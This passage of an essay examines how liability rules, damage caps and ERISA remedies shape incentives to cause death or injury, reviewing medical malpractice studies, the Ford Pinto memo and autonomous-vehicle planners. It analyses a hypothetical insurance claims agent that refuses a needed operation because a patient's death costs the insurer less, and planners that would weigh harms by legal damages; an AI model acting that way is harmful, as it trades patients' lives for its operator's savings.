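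Those rules let countries set a ceiling, and Germany chose €85m for all injuries caused by the same defect. If one faulty program causes accidents across a fleet, the ceiling applies to all of them together. If each victim were owed €5m, the first 17 would use up the €85m, and later victims would add nothing to the maker's strict liability. Schäfer (2026), in *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts*, a lawyer's guide for medical technology companies, says that the reform removes the ceiling without replacing it. The German bill had its first reading on 4 March 2026 and was due to take effect on 9 December, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026). It was still in parliament in June, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act* (2026).

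Removing the cap would correct the maker's incentives in the rare-disaster example only if the maker had at least $500m to lose. The directive lets member states use special funds to compensate victims of companies that cannot pay. It also doesn't settle how much a company should pay for a death, because each country decides which noneconomic losses victims can claim.

### The Illinois bill and mass harm

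In February 2026 Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which would have shielded AI developers from liability for some of the worst harms their systems could cause. The bill would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or over $100m of computing. It defined a "critical harm" as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1bn in property damage. The harm also had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI system acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

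A developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before release, would have to pay for such harm only if it had caused it intentionally or recklessly, not through carelessness alone.

Unlike an ordinary cap, which only stops liability from rising, this shield would make it fall to zero once the harm was large enough. At $2m a death, a liable developer would pay $198m for 99 deaths and nothing for 100. A developer choosing between a failure that would kill 90 people and an equally likely one that would kill 110 would therefore save money by risking the larger one. In the rare-disaster example, if the $1bn were property damage of the kind the bill covered, X would have no expected liability, while Y would still cost $5,000 a year.

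The bill did not require the 100 victims to come from one incident. A developer could have argued that a series of separate deaths added up to a critical harm, and a court would have had to decide whether the hundredth death cancelled the developer's liability for the first 99. The bill shielded only developers, so a taxi company or hospital using someone else's model would have remained liable under ordinary law.

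Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI argued that the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the bill set a very low standard, since liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on the defendant's state of mind. Gabriel Weil of Touro University objected that developers would get near-total protection in return for meeting a weak safety requirement.

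The bill never reached a vote. The Senate extended the committee deadline three times and returned the bill to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026). Illinois passed a different law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July. It requires large AI companies to write plans for reducing risk and to undergo independent audits every year, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). The law gives private parties no right to sue, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

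Members of Congress have proposed both limiting and expanding developers' liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from lawsuits over errors made when professionals such as doctors use their products, provided the developers publish certain technical information. The doctor would remain responsible, but usually cannot change the model's objective. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced that September, would apply product liability to AI systems and stop developers from using contracts to avoid it.

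### Denied claims in employer health plans

A law can also limit liability by allowing only certain remedies. Most Americans with health insurance from a private employer are in plans governed by ERISA, a 1974 federal statute. A patient whose plan wrongly refuses a treatment can sue for the benefit, and the court may also award legal fees, but the patient generally cannot recover damages for the injury the refusal caused.

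In *Aetna Health Inc. v. Davila* (2004), Juan Davila's doctor prescribed a painkiller for his arthritis, but his health plan called for trying a cheaper one first. Davila took the cheaper drug and said it caused severe internal bleeding. The US Supreme Court ruled that ERISA blocked his claim for damages under Texas law.

The patient's death can reduce the cost further. In *Rose v. PSA Airlines* (2023), a mother sued after her 27-year-old son died without the heart transplant his health plan had refused to cover. The Fourth Circuit held that the price of an operation he never had was not a benefit she could claim under the plan. It sent the case back to the lower court to consider whether she could recover money the defendants had unjustly kept. A patient who survives and pays for an operation can ask the plan for its cost, so in the states that court covers, a refusal may cost the plan less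 if the patient dies.

Consider a claims agent that an insurer has told to minimise total cost. A patient needs a $50,000 operation, and refusing it raises the chance of death by 5 percentage points. One patient in ten challenges such a refusal, wins, and costs the insurer the $50,000 plus $20,000 in legal fees. (These figures are illustrative.)

| | Approve | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Cost under ERISA's remedies | $50,000 | $7,000 |
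| Cost if the insurer also paid $2m for each resulting death | $50,000 | $107,000 |

The agent refuses under ERISA but would approve if the insurer had to pay for the deaths. Regulators, independent medical reviews and employers who might change insurers add costs that the table leaves out. Many large employers pay claims themselves and hire an insurer only to process them, so those employers keep most of the savings.

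Patients have already sued over automated refusals. In 2023 ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had used a system called PxDx to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna members then sued in a California federal court, which let part of the case proceed in March 2025. Cigna replied that the system only matches diagnoses with approved tests and procedures, and that it doesn't prevent anyone from getting care because it reviews claims after treatment. If so, the system's errors would mostly leave patients with bills rather than injuries.

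The lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns greater physical harm. It involves nH Predict, a program that estimates how long patients need care after leaving hospital. Families allege that the insurer used these estimates to cut off nursing care for elderly patients, some of whom then got worse or died. UnitedHealth says that the program does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let the breach of contract claims continue. These patients had private Medicare plans, which fall under different rules from employer plans. Both lawsuits concern how insurers decided claims, and neither shows that limits on damages influenced the software's design.

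## Has changing liability changed how much harm people cause, and which kind?

American states have changed their liability rules many times since the 1980s, so economists can check whether people took more or less care afterwards. Most of this research is about doctors. Researchers usually compare how outcomes changed in states that passed a law with how they changed in states that did not. If complications rose from 100 to 110 per 1,000 patients in states that capped damages, and from 100 to 106 elsewhere, they would estimate that the cap added 4 complications per 1,000 patients.

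A new liability rule could change the total amount of harm or replace one kind of harm with another. Suppose a hospital group causes 10 deaths and 20 disabling injuries a year, then 13 deaths and 17 disabling injuries a year after the law changes. A researcher who counted all serious harms together would find no change, because the total is still 30. But at the prices in the two-manoeuvre example, the group's annual bill would fall from $220m to $196m. Researchers would have to count deaths and injuries separately to notice the swap, and few have done so.

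### Two reforms with opposite effects on births

In *First Do No Harm?*, Currie and MacLeod (2006) studied about 2.4 million American births between 1989 and 2001, all in states that changed their liability laws during those years. They compared births in the same county before and after each change, adjusting for the mother's age, education and race, and for existing trends in each state.

One of the reforms was a cap on noneconomic damages. Another limited joint and several liability, the rule that lets a plaintiff collect all the damages from any one of several defendants, even one that was only slightly to blame. After the reform, a defendant generally had to be at least half responsible before it could owe the full amount. Supporters of both reforms wanted to reduce liability, but the two had opposite effects:

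| Outcome | Share of all births | Change after a cap | Change after joint-and-several reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean section | 21.7% | +1.2 points | −1.7 points |
| Preventable complications | 26.5% | +1.6 points | −3.5 points |
| Baby in poor condition at birth | 3.1% | None detected | None detected |

Currie and MacLeod explain the difference with a model in which a doctor weighs the effort of avoiding errors against the cost of making them. Let α be the chance of an error, B(α) the doctor's benefit from the treatment after subtracting effort, and H the expected liability for each error, including damage to the doctor's reputation. The doctor chooses α to maximise

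B(α) − Hα

A cap lowers H, so the doctor puts less effort into avoiding errors. It can also change which treatment the doctor chooses. Suppose that for a borderline patient, the chance of an error is 3 in 1,000 with a caesarean and 1 in 1,000 without, and that the caesarean pays the doctor $700 more. If each error costs the doctor $400,000, the caesarean adds $800 in expected liability, which is more than the extra pay, so the doctor doesn't operate. If a cap lowers the cost of an error to $250,000, the caesarean adds only $500, so the doctor operates. These figures are illustrative, but American doctors did earn roughly twice as much for a caesarean as for a normal delivery. If the caesarean were the safer choice, the cap would make the doctor less likely to operate.

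Joint and several liability weakens the link between how careful a doctor is and how much the doctor pays, because the doctor may pay for a nurse's mistake and the hospital may pay for the doctor's. Suppose an error costs $1m, the doctor makes one in every 1,000 births, and the hospital's staff make four. If the doctor pays 60 percent of the cost of the doctor's errors and 40 percent of the cost of the staff's, the doctor's expected bill is $2,200 per birth. If a reform changes those shares to 90 and 10 percent, the bill falls to $1,300. But each error the doctor makes now costs the doctor $900,000 instead of $600,000, so the doctor has more reason to be careful. Currie and MacLeod acknowledge that nobody can measure these shares. They assume that the reform moves them in this direction and test the prediction that follows.

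The evidence is stronger for joint-and-several reform than for caps. Only eight states changed their caps on noneconomic damages during the study, and Illinois and Ohio passed both reforms together. When Currie and MacLeod estimated the effect of each reform separately, the effects of caps disappeared, but complications still fell after joint-and-several reform. They argue that the separate estimates are misleading because the two reforms offset each other. The results for caesareans also depend on adjusting for each state's trend.

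Doctors might also record more complications to justify a caesarean. Among births without one, complications still fell clearly after joint-and-several reform, but the increase after caps was small and could have been due to chance. Part of the apparent harm from caps may therefore be a change in record-keeping.

If the estimates are right, caps left mothers worse off without making babies safer. A caesarean exposes the mother to the risks of surgery, and doctors have traditionally used it to protect the baby, whose injury could lead to the largest award. Caesareans became more common under the caps, with no detected benefit to babies' condition at birth. They should have become rarer if the caps had simply made doctors worry less about large awards for injured babies.

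Later research on births is divided. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence on liability reforms. The Kentucky Hospital Association funded the work. Of the findings on caesareans and other intensive procedures during birth, ten showed increases after reforms, ten showed decreases and 30 showed no detectable change. The evidence on joint-and-several reform and the quality of maternity care is more consistent. Six findings showed improvement, three showed no detectable change and none showed deterioration.

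The US military offers a more extreme test, because active-duty patients treated on a base cannot sue their doctors for malpractice. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found that this immunity increased caesareans, with no detectable change in the health of mothers or babies. But in a separate study of hospital care, Frakes and Gruber found that immunity reduced diagnostic procedures.

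In 2002, 18 Italian courts adopted schedules for noneconomic damages. Bertoli and Grembi's *Malpractice Risk and Medical Treatment Selection* compares 22 hospitals in those courts' districts with 19 hospitals run by the same local health authorities but under other courts' jurisdiction. It covers about 73,000 weekday births from 2001 to 2004.

Caesareans rose by 6.5 percentage points, or 17 percent, in the hospitals whose courts adopted tables. They rose by about 19 percent among low- and medium-risk mothers but only 5 percent among high-risk mothers, who were more likely to need one. The increase was larger where the tables set lower damages and where hospitals earned more for a caesarean. Bertoli and Grembi detected no significant change in complications for mothers or babies. They interpret the tables as a cut in liability because insurers set aside less money per claim afterwards. But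 the tables also made awards more predictable, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of lower awards from that of more predictable ones.

### Injuries and deaths in hospital

The best evidence that caps on noneconomic damages increase harm comes from *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022). Zabinski and Black studied five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005, which Jotwell lists as Florida, Georgia, Illinois, Texas and South Carolina. They measured harm with Patient Safety Indicators, a federal agency's counts of adverse events that hospitals can often prevent. Compared with states that did not change their laws, the five states generally had more of these events after the caps took effect.

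The increase was in non-fatal events. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that Zabinski and Black detected no change in deaths after hospitalisation. Five states that acted within about two years are also a small sample, and something else happening in those states at the time could have contributed to the increase.

The pattern does not look like a response to the relative size of damages for different harms. A cap on noneconomic damages usually reduces damages for a death by a larger share than damages for a disabling injury, so a hospital responding to that difference would let deaths rise relative to disabling injuries. The non-fatal events also include many injuries too minor for a cap to affect their damages, and a general decline in care would explain an increase in those injuries better than a deliberate trade of one harm for another.

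However, a rise in preventable deaths would be hard to see in total deaths. Suppose 20,000 patients die in a state's hospitals each year, 500 of them because of preventable errors. If those errors became 10 percent more common, 50 more patients would die, but total deaths would rise by only 0.25 percent. An ordinary flu season could hide that increase. A rise is easier to detect by counting only the deaths that poor care is likely to have caused. Courtemanche and Garuccio cite a 2012 study by Anca Cotet that did this and found that deaths from medical and surgical complications increased after states capped damages.

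In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, Frakes and Jena (2014) found much smaller effects. They used hospital records from 1979 to 2005 and health surveys from 1987 to 2008 to measure deaths from conditions such as heart attacks and strokes, avoidable hospital stays, cancer screening and injuries to mothers during childbirth. Caps had no statistically significant effect on any of these measures. The 95 percent confidence interval for hospital deaths extended to only 2 percent fewer deaths without a cap.

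A 2 percent effect is small if the question is how well malpractice law works, but it could still mean many deaths. In the example with 20,000 deaths, it would be about 400, eight times the 50 extra deaths from a 10 percent rise in preventable errors. Frakes and Jena's result rules out a large effect on these deaths, but not the kind of increase that Cotet reported.

Frakes and Jena also suggest why damages might matter so little. Courts traditionally judge doctors by what other doctors do. If most surgeons skip a check, a surgeon who skips it is probably not negligent and owes nothing, whether the damages would otherwise be $1m or $10m. The size of the award affects a surgeon's care mainly when the surgeon is unsure what a court will consider normal practice.

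Researchers studied states that stopped judging doctors by local custom and adopted a national standard instead. Quality improved substantially where the new standard demanded better care than local doctors had been giving, and it did not fall where the standard allowed worse care. Telling doctors what the law expected of them seems to have had more effect than changing how much they would pay for falling short.

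Literature reviews mostly report that liability has little detectable effect on patients. In *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020) reviewed 37 studies and concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care. They found no association with avoidable hospital stays or readmissions. Of 12 studies that used other measures, such as safety indicators and patient satisfaction, seven found no association and five found one in some of their analyses.

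*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial published with the review, objects that the review combined studies of legal changes, some of which were slight, with studies of insurance premiums and past claims. If a strong cap affects care but a minor procedural reform does not, combining them makes liability look less important than it is.

In a newer review, Courtemanche and Garuccio reach a similar conclusion about caps, which they think reduce treatment in many settings without generally making patients worse off. They caution that a null result may mean either that a law had no effect or that the data were too noisy to reveal one. They also warn that many older studies could be biased because states passed their laws in different years. Such studies may compare a state that capped damages in 2003 with one that did so in 1995. If the 1995 cap is still gradually changing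 how doctors behave, the comparison gives a wrong estimate of the 2003 cap's effect.

### More tests and fewer heart procedures

Damages can change what doctors do without changing how many patients die. *Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine* (Moghtaderi, Farmer and Black, 2017) compared nine states that adopted caps on damages between 2002 and 2005 with 20 states that had none. The study sampled about two million patients a year between 1999 and 2011 from Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans.

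Under caps on damages, cardiac stress tests, which check how the heart copes with exertion, rose by about 5 percent, and CT scans rose by about 3 percent. Caps should have reduced testing if doctors order unnecessary tests to protect themselves from lawsuits, as many say they do, a practice known as defensive medicine. Heart catheterisation, in which a doctor threads a tube into the heart to look for blockages, fell by about 4 percent, as did the combined rate of stenting and bypass surgery, the two main ways to restore blood flow. Moghtaderi and colleagues detected no change in deaths.

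A companion study by the same researchers suggests how testing could rise when the threat of lawsuits falls. Doctors checked the same share of patients for heart disease, but they gave more of those patients a stress test first instead of sending them straight to catheterisation. Fewer patients went on to catheterisation after the stress test, and fewer ended up with a stent or a bypass. A stress test is less precise than catheterisation, so it leaves more uncertainty about whether the patient has a blockage. Doctors may have become more willing to accept that uncertainty because they had less to fear from a lawsuit.

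Using a stress test instead of catheterisation avoids the risk of injuring a patient who turns out to be healthy, but the test can miss a blockage that later causes a heart attack. Suppose that switching 10,000 patients to stress tests prevents 20 catheter injuries and leads to 10 more heart attacks, two of them fatal. Two extra deaths among two million elderly patients would be too few to detect, so the lack of a detected change in mortality doesn't establish whether patients gained or lost. Moghtaderi and colleagues measured the change in treatment, but not the changes in catheter injuries and heart attacks needed to assess the change in harm.

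The size of the change in treatment is uncertain too. Stress tests were becoming more common in the nine states before the caps, so part of the increase may be an older trend. When Moghtaderi and colleagues allowed each state its own trend, the estimated fall in catheterisation became a rise. The fall in stenting might also be a response to a large 2007 trial, which found that stents did not prevent heart attacks or deaths in patients with stable heart disease who were receiving the best drug treatment.

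Economists also disagree about which procedure doctors chose. Ronen Avraham and Max Schanzenbach found that after caps, heart attack patients had fewer stents but more bypasses. A bypass is open-heart surgery with a real risk of death, so this switch would expose patients to more danger. They suggested that surgery pays better and that caps reduced doctors' liability for its risks. Moghtaderi and colleagues found that bypasses fell, and they dispute the explanation. Cardiologists usually advise patients on which procedure to have. Those who insert stents earn nothing from a bypass, because a surgeon performs it. They would therefore have a financial reason to recommend stents, and fear of lawsuits would be their reason to send patients to a surgeon, so less liability should make them prefer stents even more.

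Antibiotic prescribing may be another case in which liability changed the kind of harm. A patient can sue a doctor who fails to treat an infection, but nobody can sue a doctor for contributing to drug-resistant bacteria. Courtemanche and Garuccio cite a 2022 study by Sebastian Panthöfer, which found that doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics after caps, with no detectable rise in hospital admissions for conditions that antibiotics can prevent. The study did not measure resistance, but if fewer prescriptions slowed its spread, the caps reduced a harm that doctors cannot be sued for.

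### Accidents outside hospitals

In *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, Rubin and Shepherd (2007) found that several reforms were associated with fewer deaths. They studied accidental deaths other than road deaths in every state from 1981 to 2000, adjusting for income, unemployment, age, alcohol consumption and other differences. States that capped noneconomic damages had about 3.5 percent fewer such deaths than they would otherwise have had. Limits on product liability, interest owed before judgment and when courts could award punitive damages were also associated with fewer deaths.

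One kind of reform was associated with more deaths. Normally, an injurer owes full damages even if the victim's own insurance has already paid the bills. Some states let courts subtract the insurance payments, so an injurer who causes $100,000 of harm might owe only $20,000 if the victim's insurer has paid $80,000. Deaths were about 4.7 percent higher where courts subtracted these payments, and 2.4 percent higher where juries could only hear about them. Rubin and Shepherd estimate that all the reforms together were associated with about 24,000 fewer deaths over the whole period.

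Lower liability could save lives in several ways. If it makes medicines and safety equipment cheaper, people may buy more of them. Doctors may move to states where they face fewer lawsuits. Potential victims may also be more careful if they expect less compensation. Rubin and Shepherd could not tell which of these mattered, and many of the deaths they counted have no obvious connection to liability. Falls accounted for 22 percent of the deaths and drownings for 10 percent, while adverse effects of medical care and drugs accounted for only 6 percent.

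The estimate of 24,000 is fragile. When Rubin and Shepherd let each state follow its own trend, the effect of caps fell to about 2 percent and was only weakly significant, and the benefits of the other three reforms disappeared. The only clear result left was the increase in deaths, now about 3.5 percent, where courts subtracted insurance payments from awards. Caps may have reduced deaths, but the study gives better evidence that subtracting insurance payments, which also reduces liability, increased them.

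Even a reliable fall in deaths would not show that total harm had fallen, because the study did not count survivors' injuries. Rubin and Shepherd cite research that found some reforms increased the supply of emergency doctors by about 11.5 percent. If those doctors save accident victims who would otherwise have died, some of the survivors will be permanently disabled. Disabling injuries would then rise as deaths fell, but this would be an improvement for anyone who would rather survive.

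Motor insurance lets us test the effect of liability on drivers instead of doctors. Under no-fault insurance, a driver's own insurer pays for the driver's injuries no matter who caused the crash, and victims give up some of their rights to sue. Careless drivers then have less to fear from lawsuits, so road deaths might increase. Some economists have found that deaths did increase, while others using data from US states have found no effect. Jotwell describes the evidence from nearly a dozen studies as mixed.

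Deaths may be the wrong outcome to study, because American no-fault laws generally block lawsuits over minor injuries but still allow them over deaths and the most serious injuries. A driver who responded to these rules would worry less about causing a minor injury but just as much about killing someone. Road deaths would rise only if the same carelessness caused both, as it might if drivers texted more at the wheel. To see whether the mix of harm changed, researchers would need to compare minor injuries with deaths, and insurers' records are unreliable for this because no-fault also changes which injuries people report. The reports of drivers in China hitting victims again concern a more direct choice between death and injury, but they do not establish the drivers' motives.

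### From doctors and drivers to a firm with an objective

Most doctors never have to pay a difference in damages like the one in the two-manoeuvre example. According to Currie and MacLeod, American doctors' premiums depend on their specialty and area, not on their own record, and claims seldom exceed their insurance cover. A $2m death and a $10m disabling injury therefore have much the same consequences for a doctor, who in either case faces a lawsuit, months of worry, a damaged reputation and an entry in the federal register of malpractice payments. The doctor has a reason to avoid being sued but little financial reason to prefer the death. If researchers find no sign that doctors swap one harm for the other, we can infer little about how a company would behave if it had to pay the extra $8m itself.

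Evidence from Italy suggests that medical care changes when providers pay more of the cost of their own malpractice claims. In *Does Experience Rating Improve Obstetric Practices?*, Amaral-Garcia, Bertoli and Grembi studied births in the Piedmont region from 2002 to 2009, when malpractice premiums began to depend on past claims. The probability of a caesarean fell by between 2.3 and 3.7 percentage points, and they detected no change in complications or in babies' health. A deployer that has its own insurance fund, or whose premiums depend on its claims, is more like these hospitals than like an American doctor with a flat premium.

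Doctors also know less about the law than a company could. According to the editorial on the 2020 review, their understanding is incomplete and doesn't respond to real differences in liability. However, Currie and MacLeod found that caesareans fell during the year before a court struck down a cap, when doctors could expect courts to judge their current cases without it. Some doctors, or their hospitals and insurers, were apparently following the case. But following a single court case is much easier than estimating the average award for every kind of injury, which a company could pay a few analysts to do once for an entire fleet.

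Frakes and Jena's point about custom could apply to companies too, but its effect would depend on whether the industry has established practices. Courts have no such practices to defer to when a kind of software is new, so a deployer may be less certain of escaping liability, and the size of the award will matter more to its choices. Once an industry has settled habits, courts might treat them as the standard. If every company's cars then passed cyclists at the same small distance, a higher award for a cyclist's death might not lead any company to leave more room.

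The findings about money probably apply best to autonomous systems. Caesareans in Italy rose most where hospitals earned more from them, which is what Currie and MacLeod's model predicts when liability falls and the profitable treatment is also the riskier one. The delivery company in the two-district example had a similar reason to drive faster where damages were lower. The model's account of joint and several liability may also apply. If a deployer and a maker each pay for some of the other's mistakes, each has less reason to fix its own, even if they pay a lot in total.

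A doctor who wants to save a patient's life has a reason to take care besides avoiding damages. Currie and MacLeod include this motive in the benefit a doctor gets from treating someone. Software has no such motive unless the people who build or train it give it one. Reducing liability might therefore affect a machine that minimises cost more than it affects a doctor, although fear of bad publicity could restrain the company that owns the machine.

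None of the studies of doctors or drivers observed anyone choosing a death over an injury because the death would cost less in damages. A company that ran the same fleet in several states could provide a much better test, since its records would show how closely its cars passed cyclists and how hard they braked. If the cars took more risks with people's lives just after a state lowered its damages for death, but did not do so on similar roads across the border, that would be strong evidence that the lower damages were the reason.

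## Do makers of autonomous systems build liability into their objectives?

No maker of an autonomous system appears to have said publicly that its software weighs harms by the legal damages they would cost, and apparently no lawsuit or leak has revealed software that does. But companies seldom publish the weights their planning software uses, and they have good reasons not to write such a calculation down. The available evidence comes from planning software built by academics, old car-company memos that surfaced in court, and experiments on jurors, judges and language models.

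### A published planner that weighs injuries

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a driving planner whose code is public. For each possible path, the planner estimates the risk to every road user nearby. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by H, a harm score from 0 for no injury to 1 for the worst. Each path receives a penalty that adds together risk, discomfort and slow progress. If every path exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, the penalty includes only risk.

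The harm score comes from American crash records. Geisslinger and colleagues used a national database to estimate the chance that a collision causes at least a serious injury:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Here Δv is the sudden change in a road user's speed, which is larger for the lighter road user in a collision. The term c_area depends on where the impact lands, and all the c terms are fitted to the data. A separate version of the formula covers pedestrians and cyclists. The formula includes no damages or other legal costs, and it also leaves out property damage, age and sex.

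The planner combines everyone's risks using four terms:

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Total risk | The average risk across all road users |
| Equality | How unevenly the risk is spread |
| Worst case | The greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely |
| Responsibility | Risk to people who helped create the danger, which the planner partly subtracts |

Geisslinger and colleagues gave the terms equal weight in their tests, but they think society should choose the final weights. They deliberately leave open whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury. If the planner gave both harms in the two-manoeuvre example a score of 1, it would have no safety reason to prefer either manoeuvre at equal odds. If the death became twice as likely as the injury, it would choose B. A planner that minimised expected liability would keep choosing A until the death was more than five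 times as likely as the injury.

The law has some influence through the responsibility term, parts of which Geisslinger and colleagues compare to strict liability and to the way insurers settle rear-end crashes. The planner discounts the risk to a road user who breaks a traffic rule. In Casey's example, where five teenagers run into the road, a 60 percent discount would make them count as two people in the total-risk term, so the car would still swerve and endanger its one passenger. Above 80 percent, that term would favour hitting the teenagers, as pure comparative negligence would. But the discount can never reach 100 percent, as it in effect does under contributory negligence, and the equality and worst-case terms still count the teenagers in full. Geisslinger and colleagues did not settle how large the discounts should be, and they left the responsibility term out of their simulations.

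*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes a newer academic planner that can minimise risk from different road users' points of view. Whoever chooses the point of view decides whose injuries matter most. A company could make that choice on its lawyers' advice, and the code would still contain no term for legal liability.

### What vehicle companies disclose

Companies publish more about their results than about their objectives. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports how often its cars are in crashes that injure someone, cause a serious injury or set off an airbag, and compares these rates with those of human drivers. The figures help people judge whether the cars are safer, but software that weighs harms in very different ways could produce the same crash rates. A fleet could cause fewer deaths and injuries than human drivers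 even if its software chose a death over an injury whenever it had to cause one or the other.

In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of driving rules that would keep a car from ever being to blame for a crash. For example, the car stays far enough back to stop even if the vehicle in front brakes as hard as it can. The car must also avoid crashes that others would cause, when it can do so without causing another. The rules are based on the legal idea of fault, but they do not put a price on any injury.

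### What the Ford Pinto memo covered

The best-known example of a company pricing deaths is a 1973 Ford memo about fires caused by leaking fuel. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) reproduces its main figures:

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36m |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1m |
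| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5m |
| **Total benefit** | | | **$49.5m** |
| **Cars and light trucks to modify** | 12.5 million | $11 | **$137.5m** |

According to Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), Ford waited eight years to make its Pinto safer because a cost-benefit analysis indicated that the changes would not be profitable. Many people still believe that Ford compared the cost of a safer fuel tank with the cost of lawsuits and chose to accept the lawsuits.

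The law professor Gary Schwartz checked this story in a 1991 article, *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*. *About auto litigation* (1999), a page on Overlawyered, a website critical of trial lawyers, summarises his findings. The memo concerned American cars in general, not the Pinto. It dealt with fires after rollovers, whereas the Pinto lawsuits were about rear-end collisions. Ford wrote it for federal regulators who were considering a new safety standard, and it did not include the cost of lawsuits.

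Scholars disagree about where the $200,000 figure came from. Schwartz found that it came from the regulators' own documents, while Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, writes that Ford based it on typical court awards for a death. The breakdown of the figure supports Schwartz. A teaching handout from AGSM, an Australian business school, lists $10,000 for the victim's pain and suffering, $3,000 for legal and court expenses, and $1,000 for losses to the victim's employer. A company that loses a wrongful-death case does not normally compensate the victim's employer, so the list looks like an estimate of the cost to society. But most of the $200,000 was lost productivity, which is also the main thing courts paid for, so Viscusi is right that the figure was far too low as a value for preventing a death, even if he is wrong about its origin.

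The benefits would have exceeded the costs if each death had been valued at more than about $690,000 and the other figures had stayed the same.

The memo also contains no price inversion, because it values a death at three times a serious burn. The damages in the most famous Pinto lawsuit, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, were inverted. A Pinto caught fire after another car hit it from behind on a freeway in 1972, killing the driver and severely burning her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. According to Viscusi, the jury awarded $600,000 in compensatory damages for the death and $2.5m for the injury. If Ford had used the jury's figures in its memo, the benefits would have been about $560m, four times the cost of the change. But a company that wanted only to minimise expected liability would still have rejected the change if it expected fewer than about a quarter of victims to collect.

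A General Motors memo from the same year comes closer to a company pricing deaths for its own purposes. In it, the engineer Edward Ivey also valued each death at $200,000, though he warned that nobody could really put a value on human life. He concluded that preventing every fuel fire would be worth about $2.20 per new car "for G.M.", which matches 55 deaths a year spread over five million cars. Plaintiffs in a later lawsuit said that moving the tank away from the bumper would have cost $8.59 per car. Viscusi calculates that the benefit of preventing the fires would have been $77 per car at $7m per death, roughly the VSL when the case went to trial in 1999.

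The most direct claims that carmakers compared repairs with lawsuits come from the side seeking damages in court. In a Texas case over a seat belt, an expert for the plaintiffs testified that Ford estimated how many deaths and injuries a defect would cause and what it would cost to litigate them, and left the defect alone if fixing it cost more. In another case, a family's lawyers accused Chrysler of deciding that it was cheaper to hide a weak door latch and fight the lawsuits than to fix it. If these accounts are accurate, both companies were minimising expected liability, but neither account is a company document.

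### Why a company might not write the numbers down

The *Grimshaw* jury also awarded $125m in punitive damages, which the trial judge later reduced to $3.5m. In 1999 a California jury that had heard about Ivey's memo awarded $4.8bn in punitive damages against General Motors over six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. One juror complained that people were "just like numbers" to the company. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) reports that the award later fell to about $1bn.

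Viscusi tested this reaction in two experiments with almost 700 people who were eligible for jury service. They read about a carmaker that could have prevented ten expected deaths by spending $40m ($400 per car) on a better electrical system, but chose not to. Courts had awarded $800,000 in compensatory damages. Different groups read different accounts of how the company had made its decision, then decided whether to punish it.

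| What the company did | Share who favoured punitive damages | Median punitive award |
|---|---|---|
| Made no cost-benefit analysis | 85% | $1m |
| Valued each life at $800,000, the amount courts awarded | About the same | $3.5m |
| Valued each life at $3m, the regulator's VSL | No lower | $10m |
| Made an analysis but did not use it | 89% | $3m |
| Used an analysis and explained how such work had improved safety | 76% | $1m |

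By the regulator's standard, the company that used the $3m value made the right decision, because each life would have cost $4m to save. Yet its median penalty was ten times that of the company that made no calculation. Viscusi suspects that the $3m served as an anchor, and that jurors felt they had to exceed it to get the company's attention. The participants read short scenarios, so real jurors who heard weeks of evidence might react differently. Still, a company's lawyers could reasonably conclude from these results and the large verdicts that doing a careful analysis is riskier in court than doing none.

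Companies get mixed signals from the law about weighing a design's risks against its benefits. *Polishing up the Pinto* notes that two weeks before the *Grimshaw* case went to the jury, the California Supreme Court issued a ruling that encouraged manufacturers to do this. Schwartz thought many companies hesitated because juries found such weighing unconscionable.

Viscusi believes that General Motors learned to avoid such analyses. In 2014 it recalled millions of cars with a faulty ignition switch, which it linked at the time to 13 deaths. An investigator's 315-page report mentioned no safety study of the switch, and the company had told its staff to avoid words such as "defect". GM may have feared how juries would react, but a company might also avoid studying a fault because it does not want to pay for a recall. Viscusi points out that, at the $9.1m VSL of the time, preventing even 13 deaths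 was worth $118m, more than the roughly $100m the recall would have cost.

Jurors' hostility is more likely to make companies hide the weights than remove them, because a driving planner must still treat a collision as worse than a delay by some amount. A line of code that set the cost of a death at $2m would be excellent evidence for a plaintiff, but a neural network trained on past payouts would contain no such line.

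### Buyers, judges and recent verdicts

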